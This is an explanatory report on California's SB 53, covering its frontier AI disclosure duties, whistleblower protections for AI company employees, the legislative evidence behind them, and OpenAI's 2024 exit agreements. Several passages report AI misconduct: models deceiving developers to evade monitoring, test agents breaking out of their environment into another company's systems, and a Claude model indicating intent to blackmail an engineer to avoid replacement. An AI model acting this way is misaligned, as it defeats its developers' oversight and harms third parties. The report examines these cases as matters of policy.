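# The evidence behind whistleblower protections for AI company employees in California's SB 53

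## What SB 53 requires companies to disclose and which employees it protects

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers the AI models that take the most computing power to build. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of these models to disclose how they manage the risk of a catastrophe. It also adds a chapter to the state's Labor Code that forbids developers from silencing or punishing certain employees who report that risk.

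SB 53 leaves each company to design and describe its own safety practices. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, explains that the state trusts companies to manage the risk because they hold much of the technical expertise, and gives public bodies the power to check their claims. Officials need a reason to doubt a claim before they check it, and an employee may be the only person who has one. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis from the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), therefore treats the employee protections as a way to enforce the disclosure duties.

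People who defend the protections usually cite three sets of events. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had departing employees sign exit agreements that tied equity they had already earned to their silence about the company. In June 2024, current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" about the technology's risks. Around the same time and later, safety staff left their companies and publicly explained why.

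### The disclosure duties

As enacted, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", defined as people or companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. The heavier duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year.

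Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk, which is defined narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must do one of three things: give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evade the control of its developer or user. A fall in the value of shares does not count as property damage. LawAI points out that a cyberattack directed by a human does not qualify under the cyberattack heading, however large the damage.

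A large developer must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework", a document that describes how it handles these risks. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities could become dangerous, the safeguards that follow, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights (a trained model's numerical parameters), and the risks of using a model inside the company before anyone else has it. The developer must review the framework every year and, when it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The company decides what to promise under each topic. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for instance, sorts the risk of cyber offence into three tiers. The top tier includes models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

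Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must give the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses, any general restrictions, and a way for people to contact the company. A large developer must also include summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. A company meets the requirement if it already publishes this information in a "system card", the document that usually accompanies a model's release.

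Other information goes only to the state. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page hosts the confidential portal for these summaries.

Through the same portal frontier developers report critical safety incidents, and members of the public may do so too. The statute recognises four kinds:

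- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

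A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must report it within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, such as a police or public safety agency.

Only the last item on that list can apply before anyone is harmed. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state held that the break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). OpenAI then asked for a wider law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's proposal that developers be required to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could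 breach a third party's security.

Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from the California Public Records Act, so journalists and researchers cannot obtain them by request. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will send the Legislature and the Governor an anonymized, aggregated report on incidents each year.

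SB 53 also prohibits all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers may not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. The law exempts statements that are made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances.

A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a forbidden statement, fails to report an incident or does not follow its own framework. Late amendments lowered the maximum from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. Smaller frontier developers owe some of the same duties, but the penalty clause does not mention them.

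### The employee protections

Sections 1107 to 1107.2 of the Labor Code protect a "covered employee", whom the statute defines as an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". It is unsettled how many people this definition covers, and a court may have to decide. The Labor Code's list of critical safety incidents is slightly wider than the one elsewhere in SB 53, because it includes unauthorized access to model weights that causes only property loss. LawAI suggests that anyone who works on information security could therefore qualify. On a narrow reading, the term might cover only the safety team, or only the members of that team who deal with catastrophic risk.

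A covered employee may report information if they have reasonable cause to believe it shows either that the developer poses a "specific and substantial" danger to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated the disclosure part of SB 53. The employee's belief does not have to be correct. The danger may come from any of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, because this chapter of the Labor Code uses the computing threshold to determine which companies are covered, but not which models.

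To be protected, the employee must report either outside the company, to a federal authority or the Attorney General, or inside it, to someone with authority over them or to a covered colleague who has the power to investigate or correct the problem. The employee may also use the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline. The statute does not list journalists or the general public as recipients. It also does not define "federal authority," and Tech Policy Press' *California's new AI law misses the mark on whistleblower protections* notes that the term may or may not include a member of Congress.

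If a report describes a violation, the Attorney General can sue. If it describes a lawful but dangerous activity, LawAI find no clear mandate for the office to intervene, though the Attorney General may pass the report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The office does seek such information. At the start of October 2026, it served a subpoena on OpenAI and asked anyone who knew of similar cybersecurity incidents or risks to come forward (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In November it sued the company, alleging that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and misled the public (California Department of Justice, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

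A frontier developer may not retaliate against an employee for a report that meets these conditions. It also may not "make, adopt, enforce, or enter into" a rule, policy or contract that prevents such a report. On its face, the word "enforce" covers agreements that employees signed before the law existed. The ban applies only to protected reports, so SB 53 does not generally outlaw confidentiality clauses or clauses that forbid criticism of the company.

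Every frontier developer must tell its covered employees about these rights, either through a permanent workplace notice or through a yearly written notice that they acknowledge. A large developer must also run an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. Each month, it must update the person who made the report on the investigation and on what the company has done. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any officer or director accused in the report. An employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. LawAI observes that an employee with an honest but weakly founded worry may therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under this section if the company identifies them and retaliates.

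An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, but no private person can enforce the disclosure duties, according to the law firm Steptoe's guide, *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*. The employee must first show that their report more likely than not contributed to the company's action against them. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have done the same for legitimate and independent reasons. An employee who wins may recover attorney's fees. A judge can also order temporary relief while the case runs, and cannot suspend that order while the company appeals. When deciding whether to grant the relief, the judge must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees.

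The public penalty for retaliation is small by comparison. LawAI put it at up to $10,000 per violation, under older Labor Code provisions that SB 53 did not change. For a company with more than $500 million in revenue, damages from an employee's lawsuit are more likely to deter retaliation.

### Section 1102.5 and the link between the two parts

California had a whistleblower law before SB 53. Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code protects employees in every industry who report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of law. They may report to any government or law enforcement agency, to a superior, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the violation. The law does not cover independent contractors.

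Section 1102.5 is weak on AI risks because it protects only reports of legal violations. Suppose that in 2024 a company had decided to give an internal model wide access to the company's systems even though tests suggested the model would try to evade oversight. If no statute or regulation forbade this, Section 1102.5 would not have stopped the company from firing an employee who warned the state. SB 53 closes this gap for covered employees, who are now protected when they report a catastrophic risk even if the company is breaking no law. Other employees still lack this protection.

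The disclosure duties also help those other employees, because any employee may report a breach of the law under Section 1102.5, and each duty creates a new way to break the law. SB 53 states that it leaves this right intact, including for people who are not covered employees. An accountant or a recruiter at a large frontier developer who learns that the company hid a critical safety incident, published a misleading risk summary or ignored its own framework can therefore report it with protection. They can also report it directly to the Office of Emergency Services, which is a government agency but is not on the list of recipients for reports of catastrophic risk as such.

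In a hypothetical case, a large frontier developer releases a model with a transparency report. The report describes a test of whether the model could guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen, and gives a reassuring result. An engineer who maintains the company's test servers looks for the logs and discovers that nobody ran the test.

The company appears to have made a false statement about catastrophic risk. If its framework promised the test, it has also failed to comply with the framework. Section 1102.5 protects the engineer if she tells the Attorney General or a manager, even if she is not a covered employee, because she is reporting a suspected violation. The company might respond that the person who wrote the report believed, honestly and reasonably, that the test had taken place. That defence could defeat the charge of making a false statement, but not the charge of failing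 to comply with the framework. The engineer would keep her protection either way, because it depends on what she had reasonable cause to believe.

If the company had never promised the test or claimed to have run it, its silence would probably break no duty. If the engineer still thought the omission reckless, she could report it with protection only if she was a covered employee and had reasonable cause to believe there was a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. Under either version of the facts, neither section lists newspapers as protected recipients if she wanted to take her logs to one.

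What an employee may report thus depends heavily on what the company chose to write down. OpenAI's framework says the company "may" seek input from external experts, wording that is hard to violate. Companies can also put more ambitious promises in separate documents. Anthropic uses one framework to comply with SB 53 and keeps its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Breaching the voluntary policy would not in itself breach the framework, although a false public statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk could still break the law.

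In the closest real dispute so far, the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own safety framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act autonomously over long periods, that this one could not, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The Midas Project could bring its complaint because OpenAI's promise and the account of the release were both public. Nobody outside the company could have made the engineer's discovery by comparing public documents, since the published result would have matched the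 published promise.

### Which companies the law reaches

Published counts of the companies under SB 53 disagree. On 26 January 2026, LawAI found only two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and classed only OpenAI as large. That count now looks too low, and probably was then, because Anthropic had already released its SB 53 framework on 19 December 2025 and placed itself among the frontier developers that the law concerns. Anthropic was the first major AI company to release one, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). On 28 May 2026, OpenAI announced its Frontier Governance Framework, which it describes as its framework under the act (OpenAI, 2026). Only large frontier developers are required to have such a framework, so both companies seem to accept that they are large frontier developers.

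Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* gives a higher figure, about five to eight companies, and names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. It also states that no current model meets the computing threshold, which is hard to reconcile with its list and contradicts LawAI's finding about OpenAI and xAI. Google, Meta and Microsoft all earn far more than $500 million a year, so their coverage depends on whether they have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are the most likely to be covered, and Google, Meta and Microsoft probably are too.

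By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. Any change in who counts as a frontier developer would also change whose employees the Labor Code chapter protects, because the chapter uses the definition from the disclosure part of the law.

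## What the legislative record cites as evidence

Before a committee of the California Legislature votes on a bill, its staff write an analysis that explains the bill, gives reasons for and against it, and quotes from letters the committee has received. The analyses of SB 53 contain a good deal of evidence that advanced AI models could be dangerous, but much less on whether AI companies had silenced or punished employees who warned of danger. On the treatment of employees, the Senate Judiciary Committee, the Assembly's privacy committee and the staff who wrote analyses for the floor votes relied almost entirely on argument. Their passages on whistleblowers do not mention OpenAI's exit agreements, the "right to warn" letter or the departures of safety staff.

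Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote SB 53 after Governor Newsom vetoed his earlier AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024. When the Senate passed the new bill 37–0 on 28 May 2025, it contained only whistleblower protections and a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups. Wiener had added the disclosure duties by July, when the bill was in the Assembly. Senators therefore first approved the whistleblower protections as the bill's only safety measure, when nobody had reason to ask what the protections would add to disclosure duties.

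### The Senate's argument from information asymmetry

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), which staff wrote for a hearing on 8 April, makes the fullest case for the protections. Staff argued that the harm could reach millions or even billions of people, and that foundation models (large models that can be adapted to many tasks) are so complex that most government bodies cannot evaluate them without help from insiders. Employees, they argued, have the access and technical understanding to recognise dangers that an outsider would miss. Staff concluded that whistleblowers were often "the last line of defense", since there was also no comprehensive regulation and commercial pressure could lead a company to neglect public safety.

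The argument for whistleblower protections depends on two claims. The first is that insiders know things about serious risk that regulators do not. The staff explained why this would be so, and it is plausible for any technology that private companies develop in secret. The second is that insiders cannot safely pass on what they know. The staff described what could happen "when" employees cannot speak up, but did not show that any employee had been in that position. Their discussion of whistleblowers names no company and cites no case or study. The analysis's only footnote supports the section on CalCompute and cites a Washington Post article about universities that cannot afford AI research.

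At the end of the session, senators deciding whether to accept the Assembly's changes received the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), dated 12 September. It repeats two of the April paragraphs almost word for word, including the phrase "last line of defense", but changes "are" to "can be" in the committee's statement that whistleblower protections are crucial. It omits the paragraphs on information asymmetry and the lack of regulation.

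The staff may have dropped those paragraphs because the bill now contained disclosure duties, which would reduce both problems. They did not add an explanation of what employees could reveal beyond the new disclosures. The omission may also mean very little, because the staff did not update the document very carefully. It still quotes Wiener as saying that the Attorney General could change which companies the law covers, a power the amendments had removed.

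### The sponsors' claim about contracts

The advocacy groups Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill. Their joint letter, which the Senate Judiciary Committee quoted in April, contains the only direct claim about how AI companies treat employees who might speak out. They wrote that companies in general offer or require broad non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements, which often forbid nearly every disclosure that the law does not expressly protect. A non-disclosure agreement forbids revealing confidential information, and a non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism even when it reveals nothing confidential. The sponsors argued that these agreements can stop an employee from taking an honest safety concern to a government authority.

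A committee could have checked this claim by asking for the contracts. The quoted part of the letter does not name a company that used such an agreement, reproduce a clause, or describe an employee who stayed silent because of an agreement. The sponsors wrote the letter almost a year after OpenAI's agreements became public, so they could have cited a well-known example.

The same letter reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Microsoft already had internal processes for raising concerns. The sponsors cited this as evidence that the bill's requirement for an anonymous internal channel would place little burden on companies. The existing processes also suggest that this requirement was less urgent. However, a channel does not protect the person who uses it. The sponsors added that employees might avoid reporting to their supervisors for fear of dismissal, but they gave no example of a dismissal.

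The bill's wording came closer to addressing the sponsors' complaint as it was amended. In April it would have barred a developer from making or enforcing a "rule, regulation, or policy" that prevented a protected report, but it did not mention contracts. By July it also barred a developer from agreeing to "enter into" such a "contract", and separately banned contracts that would prevent reports under Section 1102.5, the state's general whistleblower law. Someone apparently thought contracts needed to be named, but the analyses do not record who proposed the change or why.

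The Secure AI Project and its allies left out the complaint about contracts when they sent a new letter for the July hearing. Staff reprinted that letter in September in the Senate floor analysis and in an Assembly analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). It defends the whistleblower provisions only by citing a report that the Governor had commissioned. In October 2025, after Newsom had signed the bill, the Princeton researcher Sophie Luskin wrote in Tech Policy Press that restrictive agreements were "a documented practice in the industry", but she did not name a company.

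### The Working Group report

In his veto of SB 1047, Newsom wrote that any California-only approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". He then convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June 2025, and Wiener rewrote SB 53 based on it.

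The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), written for a hearing on 16 July, quotes the report's central passage on whistleblowers. Relying on an earlier survey of whistleblower laws in several jurisdictions, including the United States federal government and the European Union, the Working Group observed that existing laws tend to protect people who report on an approved subject through an approved procedure. Many of these laws protect only reports of illegal conduct, but a company might clearly create a risk and break its own policy without breaking any law. The report's example is a company that releases a model without taking the steps its safety policy requires. The group concluded that policymakers "may consider" protecting a broader range of reports and could borrow the idea of "good faith" reporting from cybersecurity.

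This argument is better supported than the Senate's because anyone can check what whistleblower statutes cover. It establishes a gap in the law, but not that anyone at an AI company had been harmed by it. The argument does not depend on such a case, since a legislature can protect a kind of report before any employee suffers for making one.

SB 53's disclosure duties close part of that gap by themselves. A large developer that skips the steps promised in its framework now breaks the law, and any employee may report the violation under Section 1102.5. The Working Group's example supports the disclosure duties at least as much as it supports a separate whistleblower chapter. The chapter is needed for dangers that no law forbids and no framework addresses, and the quoted passage contains no example of such a danger.

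In their July letter, the bill's sponsors described the passage, whose wording was only "may consider," as a recommendation to strengthen whistleblower protections, and claimed that SB 53 mirrored it. The match is partial, because SB 53 requires only good faith for reports through the company's internal channel but reasonable cause for reports to the state.

The privacy committee did not examine the whistleblower provisions. Its staff explained that they fell within the jurisdiction of the Assembly Judiciary Committee, which had analysed them thoroughly and passed the bill 12–0. The privacy committee's discussion is brief because of this division of work, so its brevity does not suggest that members thought the events at OpenAI unimportant.

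### Evidence about models and analogies with other industries

The July analysis contains empirical evidence, nearly all of it about what AI models can do. Students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used chatbots to identify four pathogens that could cause a pandemic, and obtained instructions for making them, within an hour. Researchers altered a drug-design system to seek toxicity instead of avoiding it, and within six hours it had generated 40,000 potential chemical weapons. The staff also described a test in which Anthropic told a Claude model that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. In July they wrote that the model "blackmailed the engineer", but by September they had softened this to say that it had indicated an intent to do so.

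These findings bear on whether there is a risk worth reporting. The committee got all of them from academic papers, news articles and documents that AI companies chose to publish. The blackmail test comes from Anthropic's system card. To show that models were approaching dangerous thresholds, the committee used statements that Google and OpenAI had published about their latest models. The evidence therefore shows that publication by companies can inform lawmakers, which is a reason to make it compulsory, but it cannot show how much companies were leaving out.

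Legislators also used comparisons with other industries to support other parts of the bill. The Working Group had pointed to the tobacco industry, which hid its knowledge that smoking causes lung cancer, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection used this history to justify transparency reports. The committee argued for independent audits on the grounds that the energy industry had privately simulated the future harms of its products. Wiener agreed in July to require audits from 2030, but amendments removed the requirement before the bill became law.

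Either history could support a case for protecting whistleblowers, since a company willing to hide its research might also file a misleading report about it, but the committee did not make that argument. Even then, the analogy would show only that companies in other industries have concealed serious harms and that AI companies might have similar motives. Showing that AI companies have also concealed harms would require evidence from those companies.

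The Assembly analyses come closest to mentioning the three events in a footnote to a passage on when AI might match human abilities. There the staff cited *AI 2027*, a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI in 2024 and signed the "right to warn" letter, but the staff cited him only as a forecaster. The bill's registered supporters in September included his organisation, the AI Futures Project, along with the Midas Project and the Signals Network, which assists whistleblowers. The analyses list these groups but don't reproduce their letters, so the groups may have raised the events in writing.

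### The enacted finding and the September hearing

The Legislature listed its reasons in the bill as findings. According to the draft printed in July, a "significant information asymmetry" can develop when companies study the effects of their own technology and the public cannot see the data. The finding on whistleblowers reads: "Whistleblower protections and public-facing information sharing are key instruments to increase transparency." Tech Policy Press quotes the same sentence from the law as enacted.

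This finding states what the Legislature believed without citing evidence, but it does show how lawmakers' view of the provisions changed. In April, lawmakers treated whistleblowers as a substitute for regulation that did not exist. In the final law, they treated whistleblowers as one of two ways to get information from companies, the other being what companies publish themselves. They did not say which facts they expected from each.

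The privacy committee heard the bill a second time on 11 September because the Assembly had amended it heavily. CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), a transcript of the hearing, records that each side could call two witnesses, who had two minutes each. Adam Billen of Encode compared AI with social media, which he thought had gone wrong for lack of regulation. The other supporting witness spoke about CalCompute. No speaker mentioned OpenAI's agreements, the letter or the resignations.

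The committee's vice chair, Diane Dixon, asked whether people with bad intentions would obey such a law. Wiener replied that the bill covered the few companies able to build the largest models. The chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, later answered Dixon's question by pointing to the whistleblower protections. She argued that bad actors would not identify themselves, but that well-meaning people inside the companies could come forward if the law protected them. She added that the Working Group's report had supported such protections.

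Bauer-Kahan gave the hearing's clearest explanation of what whistleblowers might add to disclosure duties, because she addressed the case of a company that does not report honestly. Her argument was about incentives, and she did not cite a company that had misled the public or an employee who would have exposed it. The committee passed the bill 12–1.

Senator Scott Wiener's press release *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, issued the week after the bill passed, also relies on the Working Group report and on companies' existing voluntary safety commitments. It lists whistleblower protection among the bill's main features, but none of the eight supporters it quotes, who include the computer scientist Stuart Russell and several startup founders, mentions whistleblowers.

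Anthropic also supported the bill. Its letter appears in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for the September hearing. The company welcomed "clear whistleblower protections" and wrote that the bill would formalise practices that it and other developers already followed. It warned that without a law, competition could give developers growing reasons to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. Anthropic's account of that pressure deserves some weight because it is a developer itself, but it was predicting what companies might do and did not report that any had silenced its staff.

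### Opponents' objections

The Senate Judiciary Committee listed no opposition to SB 53 in April. Objections to the whistleblower provisions appear in the July analysis, after Wiener had turned the bill into a broader transparency measure. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, thought the definition of catastrophic risk was so vague that whistleblowers and regulators could interpret it however they liked. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) and several technology trade groups asked for safeguards because they feared that abuse of the provisions could damage a developer's trade secrets, intellectual property and reputation. They wrote that even a rule limited to people who work on serious risks might cover everyone who tests a model or works on trust and safety.

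They also opposed counting contractors as employees, because this could confuse who is an employee for other legal purposes. They suggested the term "covered person" for both groups. Lawmakers instead dropped contractors altogether. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in September that, as a result, outside auditors and red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses, would have no protection under the new chapter.

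The bill partly addresses the concern about trade secrets, because it permits employees to report outside the company only to public authorities and exempts their reports to the Attorney General from public records requests. A mistaken report could still lead to an investigation, which would take up the company's time and perhaps do some harm to its reputation.

By September, CalChamber, the trade group TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed the whole chapter. In their letter, they accused the bill of rewriting California's whistleblower law "for just one industry". They argued that existing law already covered AI, and that because it protected reports of illegal acts, everyone could tell which reports qualified. The sponsors had answered this in April. They argued that in older industries a serious hazard usually breaks some safety rule, so an employee who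 reports it is protected, whereas dangerous conduct at an AI company might break none. Both sides in effect agreed that existing law protects only reports of illegal conduct, but the sponsors thought this left out the most important cases.

The trade groups named two laws that they believed already provided these protections, but neither fills the gap. Section 6310 of the Labor Code protects workers who report unsafe working conditions, but a model could help someone build a weapon without making its developer's workplace unsafe. The groups also wrote that the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects reports of "substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety". That act protects employees of publicly traded companies who report fraud, chiefly against shareholders, and OpenAI and Anthropic were both privately held. The quoted wording resembles that of the federal Whistleblower Protection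 Act, which covers government employees.

The trade groups' remaining objection, which is harder to dismiss, was that researchers experiment in unfamiliar conditions and may disagree sharply about what counts as a risk. An employee could sincerely believe that work is reckless when most colleagues consider it normal. The bill requires reasonable cause and a "specific and substantial danger", but the trade groups called these terms "inherently subjective". The July version had required only that the company's activities pose a catastrophic risk, so the groups were now objecting to words that made protection harder to obtain.

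Luskin, by contrast, argued that the same threshold is so high and so open to interpretation that companies will contest every claim and employees will rarely win. Both she and the trade groups expected disputes over its wording, and the analyses contain no example of a danger that would meet it.

Supporters cited no case of a company silencing an employee, and opponents cited no case of an employee abusing whistleblower law. The state had no estimate of how often either would happen. According to the fiscal summary in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses document, the Labor Commissioner's cost of enforcing the whistleblower provisions was "unknown but potentially significant" because it would depend on the number of violations.

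## OpenAI's exit agreements and the threat to vested equity

Any of the legislative committees could have cited OpenAI's exit agreements as evidence of how an AI company treated people who might speak out. In May 2024, a year before the Senate voted on SB 53, the journalist Kelsey Piper published two reports in Vox about the agreements and their threat to equity that employees had already earned. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged the threat and apologised for it the day after the first report. People still disagree about who knew of it, and the documents don't show whether it kept anyone from reporting a danger.

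### How the agreements worked

OpenAI paid its employees partly in "profit participation units", which give holders a claim on the company's future profits and serve the same purpose as shares at other companies. Units vest, or become the employee's own, on a schedule set in the employee's contract. People who work at startups often expect most of their pay to come from equity. Vox reported that they assume a company can't take back vested equity, just as it can't take back salary.

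OpenAI sent departing employees a termination letter that required anyone with vested units to sign a release of claims within 60 days "in order to retain such Units". A release of claims is ordinarily a promise not to sue an employer over past events. Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, reported that OpenAI's version also forbade former employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and even from acknowledging that the agreement existed. People who refused to sign could lose all their vested units, and so could people who signed and later broke the terms. *Articles about recent OpenAI departures*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a summary of the release that also lists an arbitration clause and promises not to recruit OpenAI's staff or interfere with its business.

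The secrecy clause made the other terms hard to detect. Former employees who had signed could not explain why they declined to comment, so outsiders could not tell whether they had no complaints or were barred from voicing them. Recruits had no easy way to learn what the company would ask of them when they left.

OpenAI's power over the units came from the earlier incorporation documents of a holding company that handled employees' equity. These documents contained the same 60-day condition. They also let the company reduce to zero the vested holdings of anyone it dismissed, "at the sole and absolute discretion of the company", and choose who could take part in sales of equity. The power over sales mattered a great deal because OpenAI was private and employees could not sell their units on a stock exchange. They had to wait for a "tender offer", an occasional event where the company lets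 current and former employees sell.

In two cases that Piper reviewed, the termination papers expired after seven days. One employee asked for another week to study them, and OpenAI refused. When a second asked for two more weeks, OpenAI wrote that "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity". Most people signed. When one man declined and consulted a lawyer, OpenAI sent him new papers and threatened instead to exclude him from future tender offers unless he signed.

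### What a departing employee stood to lose

Suppose a researcher left OpenAI in early 2024 with vested units worth $2 million, about 85% of her wealth, and other savings of $350,000. If she signed the exit agreement, she kept the units and could sell some at the next tender offer. If she criticised the company's safety practices five years later, she risked losing any units she still held.

A departing employee with $2 million in vested equity who refused to sign the exit agreement could lose that equity after 60 days. Under the later wording, she might keep it on paper but be unable to sell it, perhaps for years. She had seven days to decide, which might not be enough time to find a lawyer.

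Companies more commonly offer extra severance pay in return for a promise of silence. If OpenAI had offered the researcher $50,000 on those terms, she could have declined without losing anything. Under the actual terms, she risked losing money she had already earned if she declined. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening vested equity in this way was "egregious and unusual".

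### The reports of May 2024 and OpenAI's response

Piper's first report appeared on 17 May 2024, days after the two leaders of OpenAI's team for long-term AI safety resigned. She presented the agreement as the reason former employees said so little about the company. After publication, an OpenAI spokesperson told her that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. People close to the company understood this as a change of policy. When Piper asked whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

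Altman made the same assurance on social media the next day. He acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision about "potential equity cancellation" and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". In a leaked message to employees, Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, said that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

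The second report, on 22 May, reproduced the key documents. Kwon and Diane Yoon, then OpenAI's vice president of people, had signed a termination letter with the 60-day condition. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the non-disparagement agreement. Altman had signed the holding company's incorporation documents on 10 April 2023. OpenAI did not respond when Vox asked whether his signature contradicted his public statement.

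Gizmodo took the documents to suggest that Altman did know of the threat. They prove that he approved the company's powers over equity, but chief executives sign long corporate documents without reading them closely, and his signature doesn't show what he remembered a year later. Kwon's position is harder to explain, because the condition was in plain language in a letter to a departing employee. What the executives knew matters for judging their honesty, but it has little bearing on the case for whistleblower protections, since employees faced the same threat whether or not Altman knew of it.

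OpenAI said it never cancelled any units. That may well be true, but it is little evidence of whether the threat worked, because if nearly everyone signed and kept quiet, the company had few occasions to cancel anything. Piper also pointed out that OpenAI could exclude people from tender offers and still truthfully say it had taken nothing back. A spokesperson told her that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that the company did not expect this to change.

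On 23 May, OpenAI told former employees in a memo seen by CNBC that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement, and would not enforce their non-disparagement or non-solicitation terms. It also promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. OpenAI made an exception for mutual agreements, in which the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. It did not publish how many people had one.

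As CNBC described it, the memo did not release anyone from confidentiality obligations. After May 2024, a former employee could call OpenAI's safety practices reckless, but could not necessarily reveal the internal test results behind that opinion. Most evidence of a serious undisclosed risk would be confidential, so the non-disclosure terms probably mattered more to a whistleblower than the non-disparagement clause that OpenAI gave up.

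Some observers doubted that the release reached everyone. *OpenAI Fallout*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that OpenAI had not promised to contact all its former employees and that anyone still bound by the agreement could not reveal it. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, another post, noted how few people had publicly confirmed their release. It suggested that former employees could state publicly that they were free to criticise OpenAI, which would make the silence of the others more informative. The idea was adapted from companies that state on their websites that they have received no secret government orders for customer data, and delete the statement if one arrives. OpenAI wrote to current and former employees again in July 2024 to confirm that their equity was safe, which makes it less likely that it had left out a large group.

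### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to sign

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, left by 18 April 2024, according to *OpenAI Exodus*, a roundup of departures published the following month. He said he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI generally more capable than humans. He refused to sign the exit agreement and believed this would cost him equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth.

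Kokotajlo's sacrifice is good evidence that employees took the threat seriously. He believed the company would carry it out, and so did the people who signed to avoid it. If OpenAI's later statements are correct, it never cancelled his units, but he could not have known that when he decided.

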